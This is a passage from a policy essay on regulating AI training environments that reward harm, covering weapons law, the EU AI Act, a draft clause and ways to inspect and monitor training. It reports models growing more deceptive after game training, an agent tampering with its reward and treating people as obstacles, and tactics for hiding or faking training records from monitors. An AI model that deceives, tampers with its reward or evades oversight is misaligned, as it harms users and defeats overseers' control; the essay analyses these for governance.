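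- States must take the prohibitions into account in the "design, development, and use" of these weapons.
- They should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning.
- They should review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets.
- They should test weapons, including in realistic simulations.

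The provision on machine learning concerns weapons that keep learning in the field, so it doesn't cover a model that was trained in a simulator and has fixed parameters by the time an army uses it. Retraining a weapon with a different reward function could well count as a modification that needs review, but the reviewers would examine the resulting weapon rather than the reward function. If an army doubled the points for a kill and the new version still complied with the laws of war, the army wouldn't have to justify the change.

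The experts adopted their final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. Austria's delegate complained at a preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

The report also changed its description of the weapons, which in earlier drafts covered components "functionally integrated" with a weapon. That left out, for instance, a weather station whose data a missile battery doesn't need. The final version covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this could include software that only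 potentially feeds into an autonomous weapon's targeting. A strike planner like Omega might then need a legal review if it passed its plans directly to such a weapon. The simulator where Omega learned would still fall outside the description, because it doesn't operate together with any weapon in the field.

In a working paper for the experts' last session, the ICRC (2026) recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly". If a weapon's developers gave it points for killing simulated soldiers, that would be good evidence that they designed it to target humans. A treaty with this wording would come close to the purpose definition, though the reward function would be evidence of a violation rather than the violation itself. The treaty would not cover AGAMOTTO, which advises a squad of human soldiers.

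Many states already have a duty to review new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objects to draft wording that would give the provisions on preventing harm less weight than the rest.

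The duty applies while a developer is still training the system. A careful reviewer would ask about that training, because a planner trained without simulated civilians may not have learned to avoid real ones. But the legal question is still how the army may use the weapon, so a reward function that ignores civilians doesn't break any rule if officers can reliably keep the finished system away from civilians.

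### The Pentagon's directive

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets the American rules for the design and development of autonomous weapons as well as their use. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, and senior officials must approve some weapons before development and again before fielding.

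Michael Horowitz, the official then in charge of the policy, told reporters in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". He added that it doesn't cover science and technology work, according to Breaking Defense. The directive probably doesn't cover AGAMOTTO, both because it is a research prototype and because it is a tool that proposes plans to people.

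The directive may soon change, or may already have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on June 5, gave the department 90 days, until September 3, to update it. In July, when the update was still pending, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* urged the department to use the update to tighten the definitions.

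*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that selects targets and decides when to strike should be treated as a weapon system in its own right. If the department accepted this, planners like Omega would be much more likely to need approval, but the officials who approve them could choose whether to examine their reward functions. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that there is no internationally agreed definition to fall back on.

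### Laws on commercial AI

The EU's AI Act of 2024 doesn't apply to AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also excludes models built solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. It therefore doesn't cover a European army's version of AGAMOTTO, a university's Werewolves experiment or the training of an unreleased chatbot.

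A company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market must keep technical documentation that regulators can request. The documentation must cover the training methods, the main design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for". That last item is the closest existing rule to a duty to disclose rewards, but it's unclear how much detail is required. A developer might write that it optimised the model for success at a wide range of tasks, without mentioning that one task rewarded the model for persuading villagers to execute each other.

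The duty also misses most small-scale training. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for documenting it only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used for the original. He and colleagues' main Werewolves run involved 180 × 36 × 8 = 51,840 games. Suppose the model processed 10,000 tokens, or pieces of text, in each. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 4 billion parameters would need about

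$$6\times(4\times10^{9})\times10^{4}\times 51{,}840\approx 1.2\times10^{19}$$

operations, leaving aside the cost of generating the games. Training the same model from scratch on 5 trillion tokens would take about $1.2\times10^{23}$, or ten thousand times as many. Somebody who downloads a free model and trains it on party games, or on war, would be nowhere near the threshold.

The Act does restrict some finished products. It bans selling or using AI that manipulates people in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. If the sales simulator produced such a system, the company would break the law by releasing it, though not by training it. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include harmful manipulation and loss of control under an accompanying code of practice. Like the effect definition, this depends on what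 the trained model does.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Reinforcement learning counts towards the total, whatever it rewards. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, such as the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The definition excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, which presumably includes most of what its armed forces do. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar. Under either law, a developer that considered combat training a catastrophic risk would have to explain how it manages that risk, but developers largely decide for themselves whether it is one.

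### Company rules and the dispute with the Pentagon

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which describes how they should behave and which the company uses in training. It contains a few firm rules, such as one against helping anyone build weapons that could cause mass casualties, but it mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways. An environment that rewarded Claude for deceiving people would work against the constitution, so Anthropic has a reason to avoid such environments, or at least to use inoculation prompting in them. But the constitution describes the model that training should produce, and many combinations of environments might produce that model. It also covers only the general-access models, so it could exclude a combat model made for one army.

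Google DeepMind kept extremely violent games out of SIMA's training, which is closer to a rule about environments, but the exclusion is based on content and applies to only one project.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about how the department could use its models. In February 2026, Amodei wrote that the company's contracts with the department had never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that it would not agree to add them. The department wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose. It threatened to stop using Anthropic's products, label the company a supply chain risk, and force the removal of the safeguards by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry.

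Anthropic's limits would not have stopped the department from training its own drones to kill simulated soldiers, and a right to use Claude for any lawful purpose does not oblige Anthropic to train it in a combat simulator. But the threat to have safeguards removed blurs the distinction between training and use. A contract clause can be deleted without changing the model, but removing the model's own tendency to refuse may require retraining it.

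Trump sided with the department in a June memorandum. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the memorandum orders agencies to terminate contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

### The nearest proposals

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently capable agent could become dangerous even if its reward has nothing to do with harming people. In their main example, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 that shows how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's observations fit both the hypothesis that its reward depends on the number on the box and the hypothesis that it depends on the number the camera sees.

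The agent can find out what determines its reward by holding a piece of paper with a "1" on it in front of the camera. If it receives a reward of 1, it has learned that only the camera's view matters. It then gains by making sure that nobody removes the paper, so anyone who might remove it becomes an obstacle.

This conclusion assumes that the agent can plan well enough to defeat human opposition, that its possible actions include interfering with the camera or its equivalent, and that it does not strongly favour the hypothesis its designers intended. Few if any of the systems described so far meet all three conditions. AGAMOTTO, for instance, has no access to anything outside its simulator.

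In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science* in 2024, Cohen and colleagues propose that governments prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. They consider testing inadequate because a capable agent may behave well during the test. Their rule depends on how far ahead and how well an agent plans. AGAMOTTO hardly plans for the long term, since its discount factor of 0.99 reduces a reward a thousand decisions away to 0.004% of its value. But the rule would ban an extremely capable long-term planner even if it earned points only for rescuing people. Someone who fears an agent with a harmless-looking reward should therefore prefer this rule to any restriction on killing in simulators.

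*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes that developers document what a system optimises, why they chose that objective, how they evaluate the system and what they have changed since. A report on AGAMOTTO would list the reward value of each soldier's death and record that Corbett switched off the rewards for kills and losses in one version. The proposal doesn't forbid any reward. It is aimed mainly at systems that affect the people they learn from, such as recommendation software, but most of the questions also make sense for a simulator.

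The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would prohibit training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and further training of an existing model above $10^{23}$. It would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. On the estimate above, the Werewolves run used about 1/8,000 of the limit for further training. The research restrictions might cover a new training algorithm because it made AI more capable, whether the developer wanted to use it for medicine or air combat.

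The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), whose signers include Nobel laureates and former heads of state, urged governments to agree on prohibitions by the end of 2026. One of its examples is a ban on deploying and using weapons that kill people without meaningful human control. A company could train and store such a weapon without violating that ban.

### Five ways to write a restriction

The table compares five designs for a rule that does depend on the training environment. The exemptions are suggestions, and changing them would change whom the rule affects.

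| Design | Who is bound | What triggers it | What is exempt | Argument it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Armed forces and companies | Training a system for use against people | Missile defence, games, closed research | Moral, and partly capability |
| Licence | Companies and their military customers | Training that teaches advanced combat or cyberattack skills | Game bots, small experiments | Capability |
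| Duty to disclose rewards | Anyone who sells or releases a trained system | Use of a covered environment | Publication of military secrets, which go to a regulator instead | Disposition, by providing evidence |
| No general-purpose models in covered environments | Developers of general-purpose models | Updating a model with scores from a covered environment | Narrow policies, closed research | Disposition |
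| Conditions on government purchases | Suppliers to the government | A bid or a contract | Everything the government doesn't buy | Disposition or capability, depending on the condition |

Only a ban would satisfy people who think it is wrong to rehearse killing with a machine, but it would also be the hardest option to agree on. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions even on the weapons themselves, according to the UN transcript.

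A licence is more flexible because the regulator can attach conditions. A company that trains dogfighting agents might have to protect the trained policy against theft, and one that trains a strike planner might have to put civilians in the simulator. But the regulator has to decide before training what an environment will teach. It would probably license whole categories, such as air combat and cyberattack, so firms that defend hospitals against hackers would need a licence for their practice networks. Defence ministries would probably also license their own projects. Licensing also does little to stop people who never apply. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or even build autonomous weapons.

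Disclosure is less burdensome, but a list of the points awarded in training is not enough. In the constructed missile example, the planner learned to attack the radar station even though it was worth no points. The regulator would also need to know which actions the simulator blocks, what instructions were in the model's prompt, and what else the developer rewarded in the same training programme. If the software adjusts the rewards during training, as it did for the capture-the-flag agents, the developer should report the final values.

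Armies can legitimately object to publishing their reward functions. In AGAMOTTO's reward function, nine losses cancel out ten kills before the bonus for winning is added. An enemy who knew this could estimate what losses the planner would accept. It seems better to give military reward functions to a regulator with a security clearance and publish only those for commercial products.

The rule for general-purpose models is the narrowest that still addresses a change in a model's disposition, and it would allow self-play on chess or tic-tac-toe. It would most affect developers who want a language model that is good at war. They could argue for an exemption if they keep the combat model separate from their other models. A legislator would then have to decide whether soldiers can accept the remaining risk for themselves and for the people near their targets.

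The rule also needs a boundary between general and narrow models. The European Commission's guidelines use an indicative threshold of $10^{23}$ training operations, together with the ability to generate language, images or video. The 4-billion-parameter model in the earlier calculation would just exceed that threshold. A 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on the same text would fall below it, although it could also hold a conversation. The threshold should count the operations used to train the original model plus any later training. Otherwise, a developer could add a little combat training to a large model and count only the operations used for that addition.

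Governments could set conditions on purchases without a new law or an international agreement. A procurement officer could require the supplier of a strike planner to hand over the reward function, the list of blocked actions and test results for scenarios with civilians. A tax office could refuse to buy an assistant whose developer had trained it to exploit simulated customers. American policy is moving towards fewer limits, but NSPM-11 targets suppliers who restrict the government, so it is compatible, at least on paper, with the government setting conditions for its suppliers.

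### A sample clause and three cases

The clause below follows the fourth of the five designs because that design is the narrowest one that still prohibits something. The clause uses the incentive definition.

> 1. A developer must not update the parameters of a general-purpose model using scores from a covered environment.
> 2. An environment is covered if a system trained in it scores higher when it is free to harm represented people than when the developer blocks every action that harms them.
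> 3. A represented person is a human who takes part in the environment, or a character that the environment presents as human, whoever or whatever controls that character.
> 4. An action harms a represented person if it leaves them worse off than they would be under a default the developer wrote down before training. The default must include the decisions the person is entitled to make. It may allow for losses that players accept by joining a game and risks that a careful person would impose.
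> 5. Paragraph 1 does not apply to research on a model that the developer keeps in a controlled setting, does not release, and does not use to produce training data for other models.

*A language model commands AGAMOTTO's squad.* Suppose that a company describes the mock village to a language model in words, keeps Corbett's reward values and plans to sell the model as an assistant for officers. The clause ought to prohibit this, but it might not. Say that the model destroys the enemy squad after 500 decisions, each of which brought it closer, and loses two soldiers. It scores

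$$10\times0.45+5-2\times0.50+500\times0.002=9.5.$$

If the developer blocks all killing, a squad that keeps approaching for the full 5,000 steps can collect 10 points. The comparison in paragraph 2 would then show no gain from harm, even though every kill earns points. In theory the squad could score higher by approaching most of the time and killing at the end, but the trained model might never learn that strategy.

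The remedy is to add a second test to paragraph 2, so that an environment is also covered if its reward function adds points for harming a represented person. This would cover the 0.45 reward for each enemy soldier but still exclude chess, because losing at chess isn't harm under paragraph 4. A company could still avoid the rule by replacing the soldiers with coloured tokens. Nobody has yet run the experiment with soldiers and tokens, and whether the law should cover tokens too depends on its results.

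*A company trains a chatbot on Werewolves.* The company copies He and colleagues' training and releases the model to customers, so the research exemption doesn't apply. The Werewolves kill villagers, but the prompt describes a party game in which a player who dies is only out of the game. The default may allow for such losses, so the training is legal. If the company deleted the references to a game and told the model that it was a murderer in a real village, the same rewards would be illegal.

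The experiments with insecure code give some support to letting a few sentences in a prompt decide the matter, but He and colleagues' model was told that it was playing a game and still became more evasive with customers. A legislator worried about this could withdraw the allowance for games in which the model talks freely to the other players and gains by deceiving them. The restriction would then cover Werewolves but not chess, Go or poker. However, the evidence for this change is thin, and it would take away one of the few kinds of conversation that software can score reliably.

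*A chatbot learns to please its users.* Several models learned to exploit simulated users in Eshuijs and colleagues' environments, where a safe answer could score as high as a harmful one. The clause would allow this training even with the additional test, because the reward function has no explicit term for harm.

Only a test of the trained model would detect this. The clause could forbid a developer from releasing a model if training had increased how often it harms represented people by more than a set margin. This would apply the effect definition early enough to protect the public.

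The margin has to apply to each group of users separately. Suppose that one user in ten is easy to exploit, and that training raises the rate of harmful answers to those users from 2% to 20% while the rate for everyone else stays at 2%. The overall rate rises only to

$$0.9\times2\%+0.1\times20\%=3.8\%,$$

so a margin of five percentage points on the average would let the model through.

The exemption in paragraph 5 would let researchers study all three cases, including the version with the tokens. But it ends when they release the model, and researchers often publish a model's parameters so that others can check their results. To stay exempt, they would have to share the parameters privately with other laboratories or publish only the code and the scores, which would make their findings harder to verify.

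## Enforcing a restriction across laboratories, simulators and countries

A company could break the sample clause by training its language model on a wargame that rewards killing, deleting the game, and releasing a model that looks like any other assistant. To catch the company, an inspector would want to see the simulator, the reward function, the training records and the finished model, because any one of these can be misleading on its own.

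### What an inspector would have to see

An inspector can learn from the simulator what a system could have practised. In AGAMOTTO's mock village, for example, an inspector could find out whether there are civilians, whether soldiers can surrender, and which actions the software blocks. But a developer could use the same village to train a system for attack, rescue or navigation. The table gives a hypothetical scoring rule for each, with one person waiting at the squad's objective.

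| Event | Attack | Rescue | Route planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decision brings the squad closer to the person | +0.002 | +0.002 | +0.002 |
| The person dies | +0.45 | −0.45 | 0 |
| The squad carries the person out | 0 | +0.45 | 0 |

The attack and the rescue differ in two lines of scoring code, and in one of those lines only by a minus sign.

The reward function is the most useful single item because it contains those lines. However, a programmer can write "objective 2 complete" where the table has "the person dies", and then only someone who also has the simulator can understand the file. The file the inspector receives may also differ from the one the developer used three months earlier. For a language model, the inspector also needs the prompts, because the sample clause allows Werewolves when it is presented as a party game but not when it is presented as a murder in a real village.

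The training records consist of the playthroughs, their scores and saved copies of the model. An inspector who looks at enough of them can see which behaviour earned points. Early in training, a squad may do nothing but walk towards the objective, as AGAMOTTO's baseline squad seems to have done throughout, and its records would look the same under all three scoring rules.

Reading 51,840 party games would be tedious, but a language model could do most of it. He and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 label the speeches in their test games for behaviour such as framing an innocent player. They kept a label only if its supporting quotation appeared word for word in the speech, and 68 of 19,798 labels failed this check. When they reviewed 40 labels themselves, they agreed with all 16 that concerned framing or white lies, but with only about three-quarters of the labels for subtler behaviour, such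 as reasoning about what another player knows. Claude could recognise lies because it had every player's role and private information, so a developer would have to keep that information in the records.

Even honest and complete records don't prove that a model is safe. Anthropic showed in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

Testing a finished model can show how it behaves, but not which training caused the behaviour. If a chatbot lies more than it used to, the cause could be a wargame, a sales simulator or even ordinary bug-fixing. To establish that the lying has increased, an inspector must also test a copy from before the training. Testing a narrow policy may reveal even less. An enemy squad and a place on the map look alike to AGAMOTTO's policy, so policies trained for attack and for route planning might behave almost identically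 until an enemy squad appears.

### The computing power behind a party game

Several laws and draft treaties single out AI training by the number of operations it takes. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model could pose systemic risks if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The Werewolves experiment shows that little of the training at issue would reach such a threshold.

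The earlier estimate for this run covered only the learning, at six operations per parameter per token. Playing the games takes about two more. He and colleagues do not report the length of their games, so 10,000 tokens per game remains an assumption. Over 51,840 games of Werewolves and two similar games, the 4-billion-parameter model then used about

$$8\times(4\times10^{9})\times10^{4}\times 51{,}840\approx 1.7\times10^{19}$$

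operations. The threshold is about 600,000 times higher.

This leaves out the other players. Gemma-3-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, played the opposing side, and frozen copies of the small model played the teammates. Suppose that every game has six players, each handling 10,000 tokens, and that the model in training plays each side equally often. It then has two teammates and three opponents on average. Another frozen copy has to process the trained model's text to calculate the term that limits how far the model drifts.

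| Part of the run | Operations (× 10¹⁹) |
|---|---|
| Model in training, playing | 0.41 |
| Model in training, learning | 1.24 |
| Frozen copy that limits drift | 0.41 |
| Teammates | 0.83 |
| Opponents | 8.40 |
| Total | about 11 |

The opponents use about five times as much computation as the model being trained. The whole run still uses about 90,000 times less computation than the EU's threshold, and would use 9,000 times less if the games were ten times as long.

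The run also requires little computing power. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform up to 989 trillion operations per second. At a tenth of that speed, to allow for the inefficiency of generating text, the run would take about 13 days on one chip, or a little over three days on four.

Exactly how the law counts operations makes little difference here. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the total for the $10^{25}$ threshold includes the training of any existing model the developer started from and the computation used to generate private training data, even data the developer discards. It excludes the training of separate reward models and any tests that do not improve the model. The guidelines don't mention opponents in a game, but their general rule is to count all computation that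 contributes to the model's capabilities. The computation used to generate Gemma's moves therefore probably counts, though a developer could dispute this.

For a model that poses no systemic risk, only computation that contributes directly to updating the parameters counts. The one-third rule for modifying someone else's model doesn't cover the run either, because the threshold is a third of the original computation and the run uses only about 1/350 of that, even with the opponents included. Anyone who doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it may use a third of $10^{23}$ instead, which is nearly the same.

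So the thresholds apply to developers rather than to kinds of training. A laboratory whose model is above $10^{25}$ floating-point operations has duties covering everything it later does to the model, including a run as small as this one. Someone who downloads a small model and gives it the same training has none. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold because tens of models were about to pass it. If the Commission raises it, fewer developers will have these duties.

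Legislators could set a much lower threshold instead. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed banning AI systems above $10^{24}$ operations and regulating those above $10^{21}$. The Werewolves run used about a ninth of the lower figure. A threshold of $10^{19}$ would catch it, but also anyone who trained the same small model on a few thousand books. Regulators enforcing a restriction on environments therefore can't use computing power to decide which training is dangerous, but at most to decide whom to inspect first.

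### Who would have to be inspected

Large laboratories are the easiest to find. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, order changes or a recall, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

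The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators demand broad access. It mentions source code, the model's parameters, the computers that host it, and every level of access that the developer's own staff have, but not training environments. A request for source code might extend to an environment's scoring code, but a developer could reply that a wargame is not part of the model. Adding a phrase that names training environments would settle the matter.

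Staffing is harder to fix. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect. Suppose a laboratory buys $100 million worth of training tasks at $1,000 each. That is 100,000 tasks, each with its own scoring rule. If an inspector needs half an hour per task, checking them all would take 50,000 hours, or about ten months of work for the whole unit. Inspectors would have to check a sample or have a language model sort the tasks first.

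*Firms that sell training environments* have a growing business. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee estimated around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product like Slack. Single tasks mostly cost between $200 and $2,000. The sellers include specialised start-ups and companies such as Mercor and Surge, which used to supply mainly human-labelled data.

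These sales help a regulator because each leaves a contract, an invoice and often a copy of the environment with someone other than the company that trains on it. But sellers can't always tell how their customers use the environments. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be hard to say how much customers use them for reinforcement learning and how much to produce examples for a model to imitate. A buyer could also replace the scoring without the seller's knowledge, so that a simulated office built for scheduling meetings rewards a model for deceiving colleagues.

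Laboratories are also building more environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities confidential. Exclusive rights to a bought environment cost four to five times as much as shared rights, which suggests that laboratories value secrecy highly. A duty that applied only to sellers would give them another reason to build in-house. A better rule would require sellers to keep a copy of what they delivered and laboratories to record what they changed.

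*Open-source libraries* raise a different problem, because the people who publish them may never train anything. In *BVR Sim*, for example, each user's settings determine whether the simulator rewards killing or only survival. Both models in the Werewolves run are free to download, and so is vLLM, the software that generated their moves. A ban on publishing adjustable simulators would restrict much harmless work and would not affect copies people have already downloaded. This is a good reason for the sample clause to apply to updating a model rather than to owning a simulator.

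Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) notes that developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to keep technical documentation about its training, unless the model poses a systemic risk. A developer who trained an open model on a wargame might therefore have no record of the reward function to hand over.

*Universities* are usually the most open. We know the value AGAMOTTO assigns to a soldier's life only because Corbett published it, and He et al. themselves reported their model's growing evasiveness. An inspector who relied on published papers would mostly catch researchers who were honest about their methods, and those researchers would soon publish less. University ethics boards usually review research on human participants, so an experiment in which every player is a program may never come before them.

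*Classified military programmes* are the hardest case. A country could let a cleared inspector examine its own programmes, much as some armies already have lawyers review their weapons in secret. Foreign inspection would be harder, because satellites can't detect a reward function as they can a missile silo, and a planner made of small models like Smack's doesn't need a conspicuous data centre. An army would also have good reason to refuse foreign inspectors, since its reward function reveals what losses it would accept.

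### Watching the chips

Inspectors who can't see the reward function might still be able to detect that training is happening. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) cites a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit to monitor computing for compliance with rules on large-scale training. In his scheme, AI chips would occasionally store a snapshot of the model they were training, and inspectors would later check that the developer's records account for it.

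Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much power. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, Scher (2025) points out that one H100 chip draws about as much power as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them draws as much as a town. He estimates that about three factories make the crucial part of all AI chips, which would make new chips easy to track. Under the treaty, a country could also call for inspection of a suspected secret data centre in another country, as countries can for suspected chemical weapons sites.

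Scher admits that small data centres are much harder to find. The treaty would not cover anything below roughly eight H100s, which together cost $200,000 to $300,000. The Werewolves run needs only four chips for three days.

Where inspectors do know about the chips, they could try to distinguish training from other work by its power use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a data centre's power use. Training repeats the same steps, so its power use has a rhythm, which is slower for fine-tuning. Inference, the ordinary use of a finished model, has no characteristic frequency because the mix of requests changes at every step. In the model, inference can produce a stronger signal than training in the same frequency band, but its rhythm is about ten times less distinct.

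*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) measured the current drawn by chips running 17 models. The current dips when a chip updates a model's parameters, and a single dip can remain visible amid a lot of inference. The study added a rule that relabels a recording as training if the dip is deep enough, with the threshold set so that none of its ordinary recordings of inference or non-AI work triggered a false alarm. It also recorded attempts to disguise training, such as slowing the chip down, splitting an update into small pieces, and mixing in inference.

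Reinforcement learning on a game can easily look like serving a chatbot, even if nobody intends to hide it. *Jet-RL* (2026) divides each training step into generating playthroughs, scoring them and updating the model, and reports that generation comes to take up most of the time. Developers usually run that stage on the same software that serves chatbots to customers. In the Werewolves run, the model plays 288 games between updates, which on four chips takes about 26 minutes.

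This matters for short measurements. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses five-second windows, counts a window as training only if it contains at least one complete update, and excludes windows with part of an update from its detection rates. An inspector who took a few five-second samples of the Werewolves run would almost certainly miss every update, but a continuous monitor would have a much better chance of catching one.

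Generating playthroughs also differs from serving customers in ways that a monitor could look for. According to *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), customers' requests arrive at unpredictable times, and the model that answers them stays the same for long periods. In training, the developer launches playthroughs in batches, samples the same tasks repeatedly, and keeps updating the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests detecting these updates by monitoring whether the parameters in a chip's memory change, and estimates that this method could be ready within three years. It also warns that a developer could split its work among many apparently unrelated customers of a cloud company.

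Monitoring GPU supply current can catch training that a developer hasn't declared. The signature check in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* suits this purpose because it is trained only on declared work and flags whatever looks different. But these measurements don't reveal what the training rewards, since eight games of chess and eight simulated massacres could produce the same dip in the current. The check would therefore support a duty to disclose, but it can't replace one.

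### Replaying the training

After a developer declares a training run, an inspector can check whether it happened as described. In a method called proof-of-learning, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals, along with the data used between them. The inspector repeats the training for some of these intervals and compares the results with the saved copies. *SciCheck* (2026) notes that later researchers found ways to fake records that pass this check, using less computation than honest training.

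Newer methods make faking harder. In *OVIG* (2026), the developer first commits to the entire record, which means that it can't change anything afterwards without being caught. Only then does a committee choose at random which parts to replay. Suppose that the developer of a 180-update run slipped nine updates from a forbidden wargame into it. If the committee replays 20 updates, the chance that it picks at least one of the nine is

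$$1-\binom{171}{20}\Big/\binom{180}{20}\approx 66\%,$$

and if it replays 60, the chance is about 98%. If the developer recorded those updates honestly, the committee sees the wargame. If it described them as something else, the replay gives a different result.

A committee can check a reinforcement learning run by replaying it only if the record includes the playthroughs and their scores, because the model produces its own training data. The committee can then repeat the arithmetic of each update, but that arithmetic is the same whether a +1 was for winning at chess or for burning down a village. The committee therefore also has to run the scoring code on the recorded playthroughs and check that it produces the recorded scores.

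The committee can easily recompute the scores for Werewolves, because the votes and deaths determine the winner. For a combat simulator, it might need the simulator itself, which could be a military secret. If a language model plays the users, the committee would need that exact model and might still get slightly different scores.

A developer could also keep an honest record and then train the model further on unmonitored chips. *Training Witnesses* (2026) addresses this by tying the record to the final model. The verifier computes a kind of fingerprint from the model's parameters and rejects the record if the fingerprint isn't in it. If a company added three days of wargames after the declared run, its model would no longer match the record. This works well for a model that the company releases or hands to a regulator, but not for one that stays inside a military base.

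*Training Witnesses* also requires the developer to declare the training algorithm in advance, which some developers cannot easily do. *SciCheck* points out that in automated machine learning, where software searches for the best training procedure, nobody knows the procedure at the start. The rewards for DeepMind's capture-the-flag agents would have been similarly hard to declare, because the software changed the value of tagging an opponent during training. The developer could declare the rule for changing the rewards, but an inspector would then have to work out from the records what the agents were earning points for.

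### Insiders, customers and tests of the model

The person who writes an environment's scoring code usually knows what it's for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a report on checking compliance with rules on large-scale AI, notes that whistleblower programmes apply to a wide range of rules. These programmes may be the only tool that can reveal an environment's purpose. For example, an employee can disclose that "objective 2" in the code was a person, or that the company restored the original rewards after the inspectors left.

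The EU's AI Office has launched a tool for whistleblowers, according to Mätzler. Miotti's draft treaty would require countries to protect people who report unlawful or dangerous AI development. California's frontier AI law protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger. A programmer who thinks a sales simulator teaches lying might not qualify under that law, so a restriction on environments would need its own whistleblower protection. That protection should also cover contractors and employees of the companies that sell environments, since they build many of them, though they often won't know how the buyer uses them.

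An employee of a classified programme who tells a newspaper or a foreign inspector about a reward function could go to prison. Protecting employees is realistic only when they report to someone with a clearance, such as an inspector general or a parliamentary committee, which means the government that runs the programme is policing itself.

A customer can set requirements in a contract that a regulator would need a law to impose. *OVIG* is designed for a customer who specifies the training and a supplier who carries it out and is paid only if every replayed part passes. A procurement officer could use the same arrangement to buy a strike planner, writing the reward function and the list of blocked actions into the specification. Governments already set conditions on the AI they buy. In October 2026, Harper reported that the Pentagon had issued purchasing guidance to support President Trump's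 directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". But a purchase condition only binds the supplier to what the customer wants, so it would not restrain an army that wants a ruthless planner.

Tests of the finished model need the least cooperation, since a tester can ask a chatbot questions without seeing any code. He and colleagues recommend that anyone who trains social agents this way outside research should monitor how their deceptive behaviour changes, both in games and elsewhere. A clean result proves less than it seems to. If a model gives no harmful answer in $n$ independent tests, the tester can be 95% confident that its rate of harmful answers to such questions is below about

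$$\frac{3}{n},$$

so 300 clean answers only rule out rates above 1%. And the result applies only to questions like the ones in the test. A model with conditional misalignment could pass all 300 and then misbehave in a crisis that resembles its wargames.

The developer could also record the test questions and train the model to answer them well. The Commission's regulation guards against this by letting evaluators require a developer to switch off any logging that would track the evaluators' activity.

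Tests would be most useful for deciding where to look. They can't show which environment a model trained in, so they can't prove a breach of the sample clause's first paragraph. But if a new model deceives people noticeably more often than the one it replaced, a regulator with 36 staff would have good reason to examine that developer's scoring code rather than someone else's 100,000 tasks.

### Two regimes from biology

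Biologists have long had to deal with research that can serve both medicine and war. Two sets of rules resemble the definitions compared earlier.

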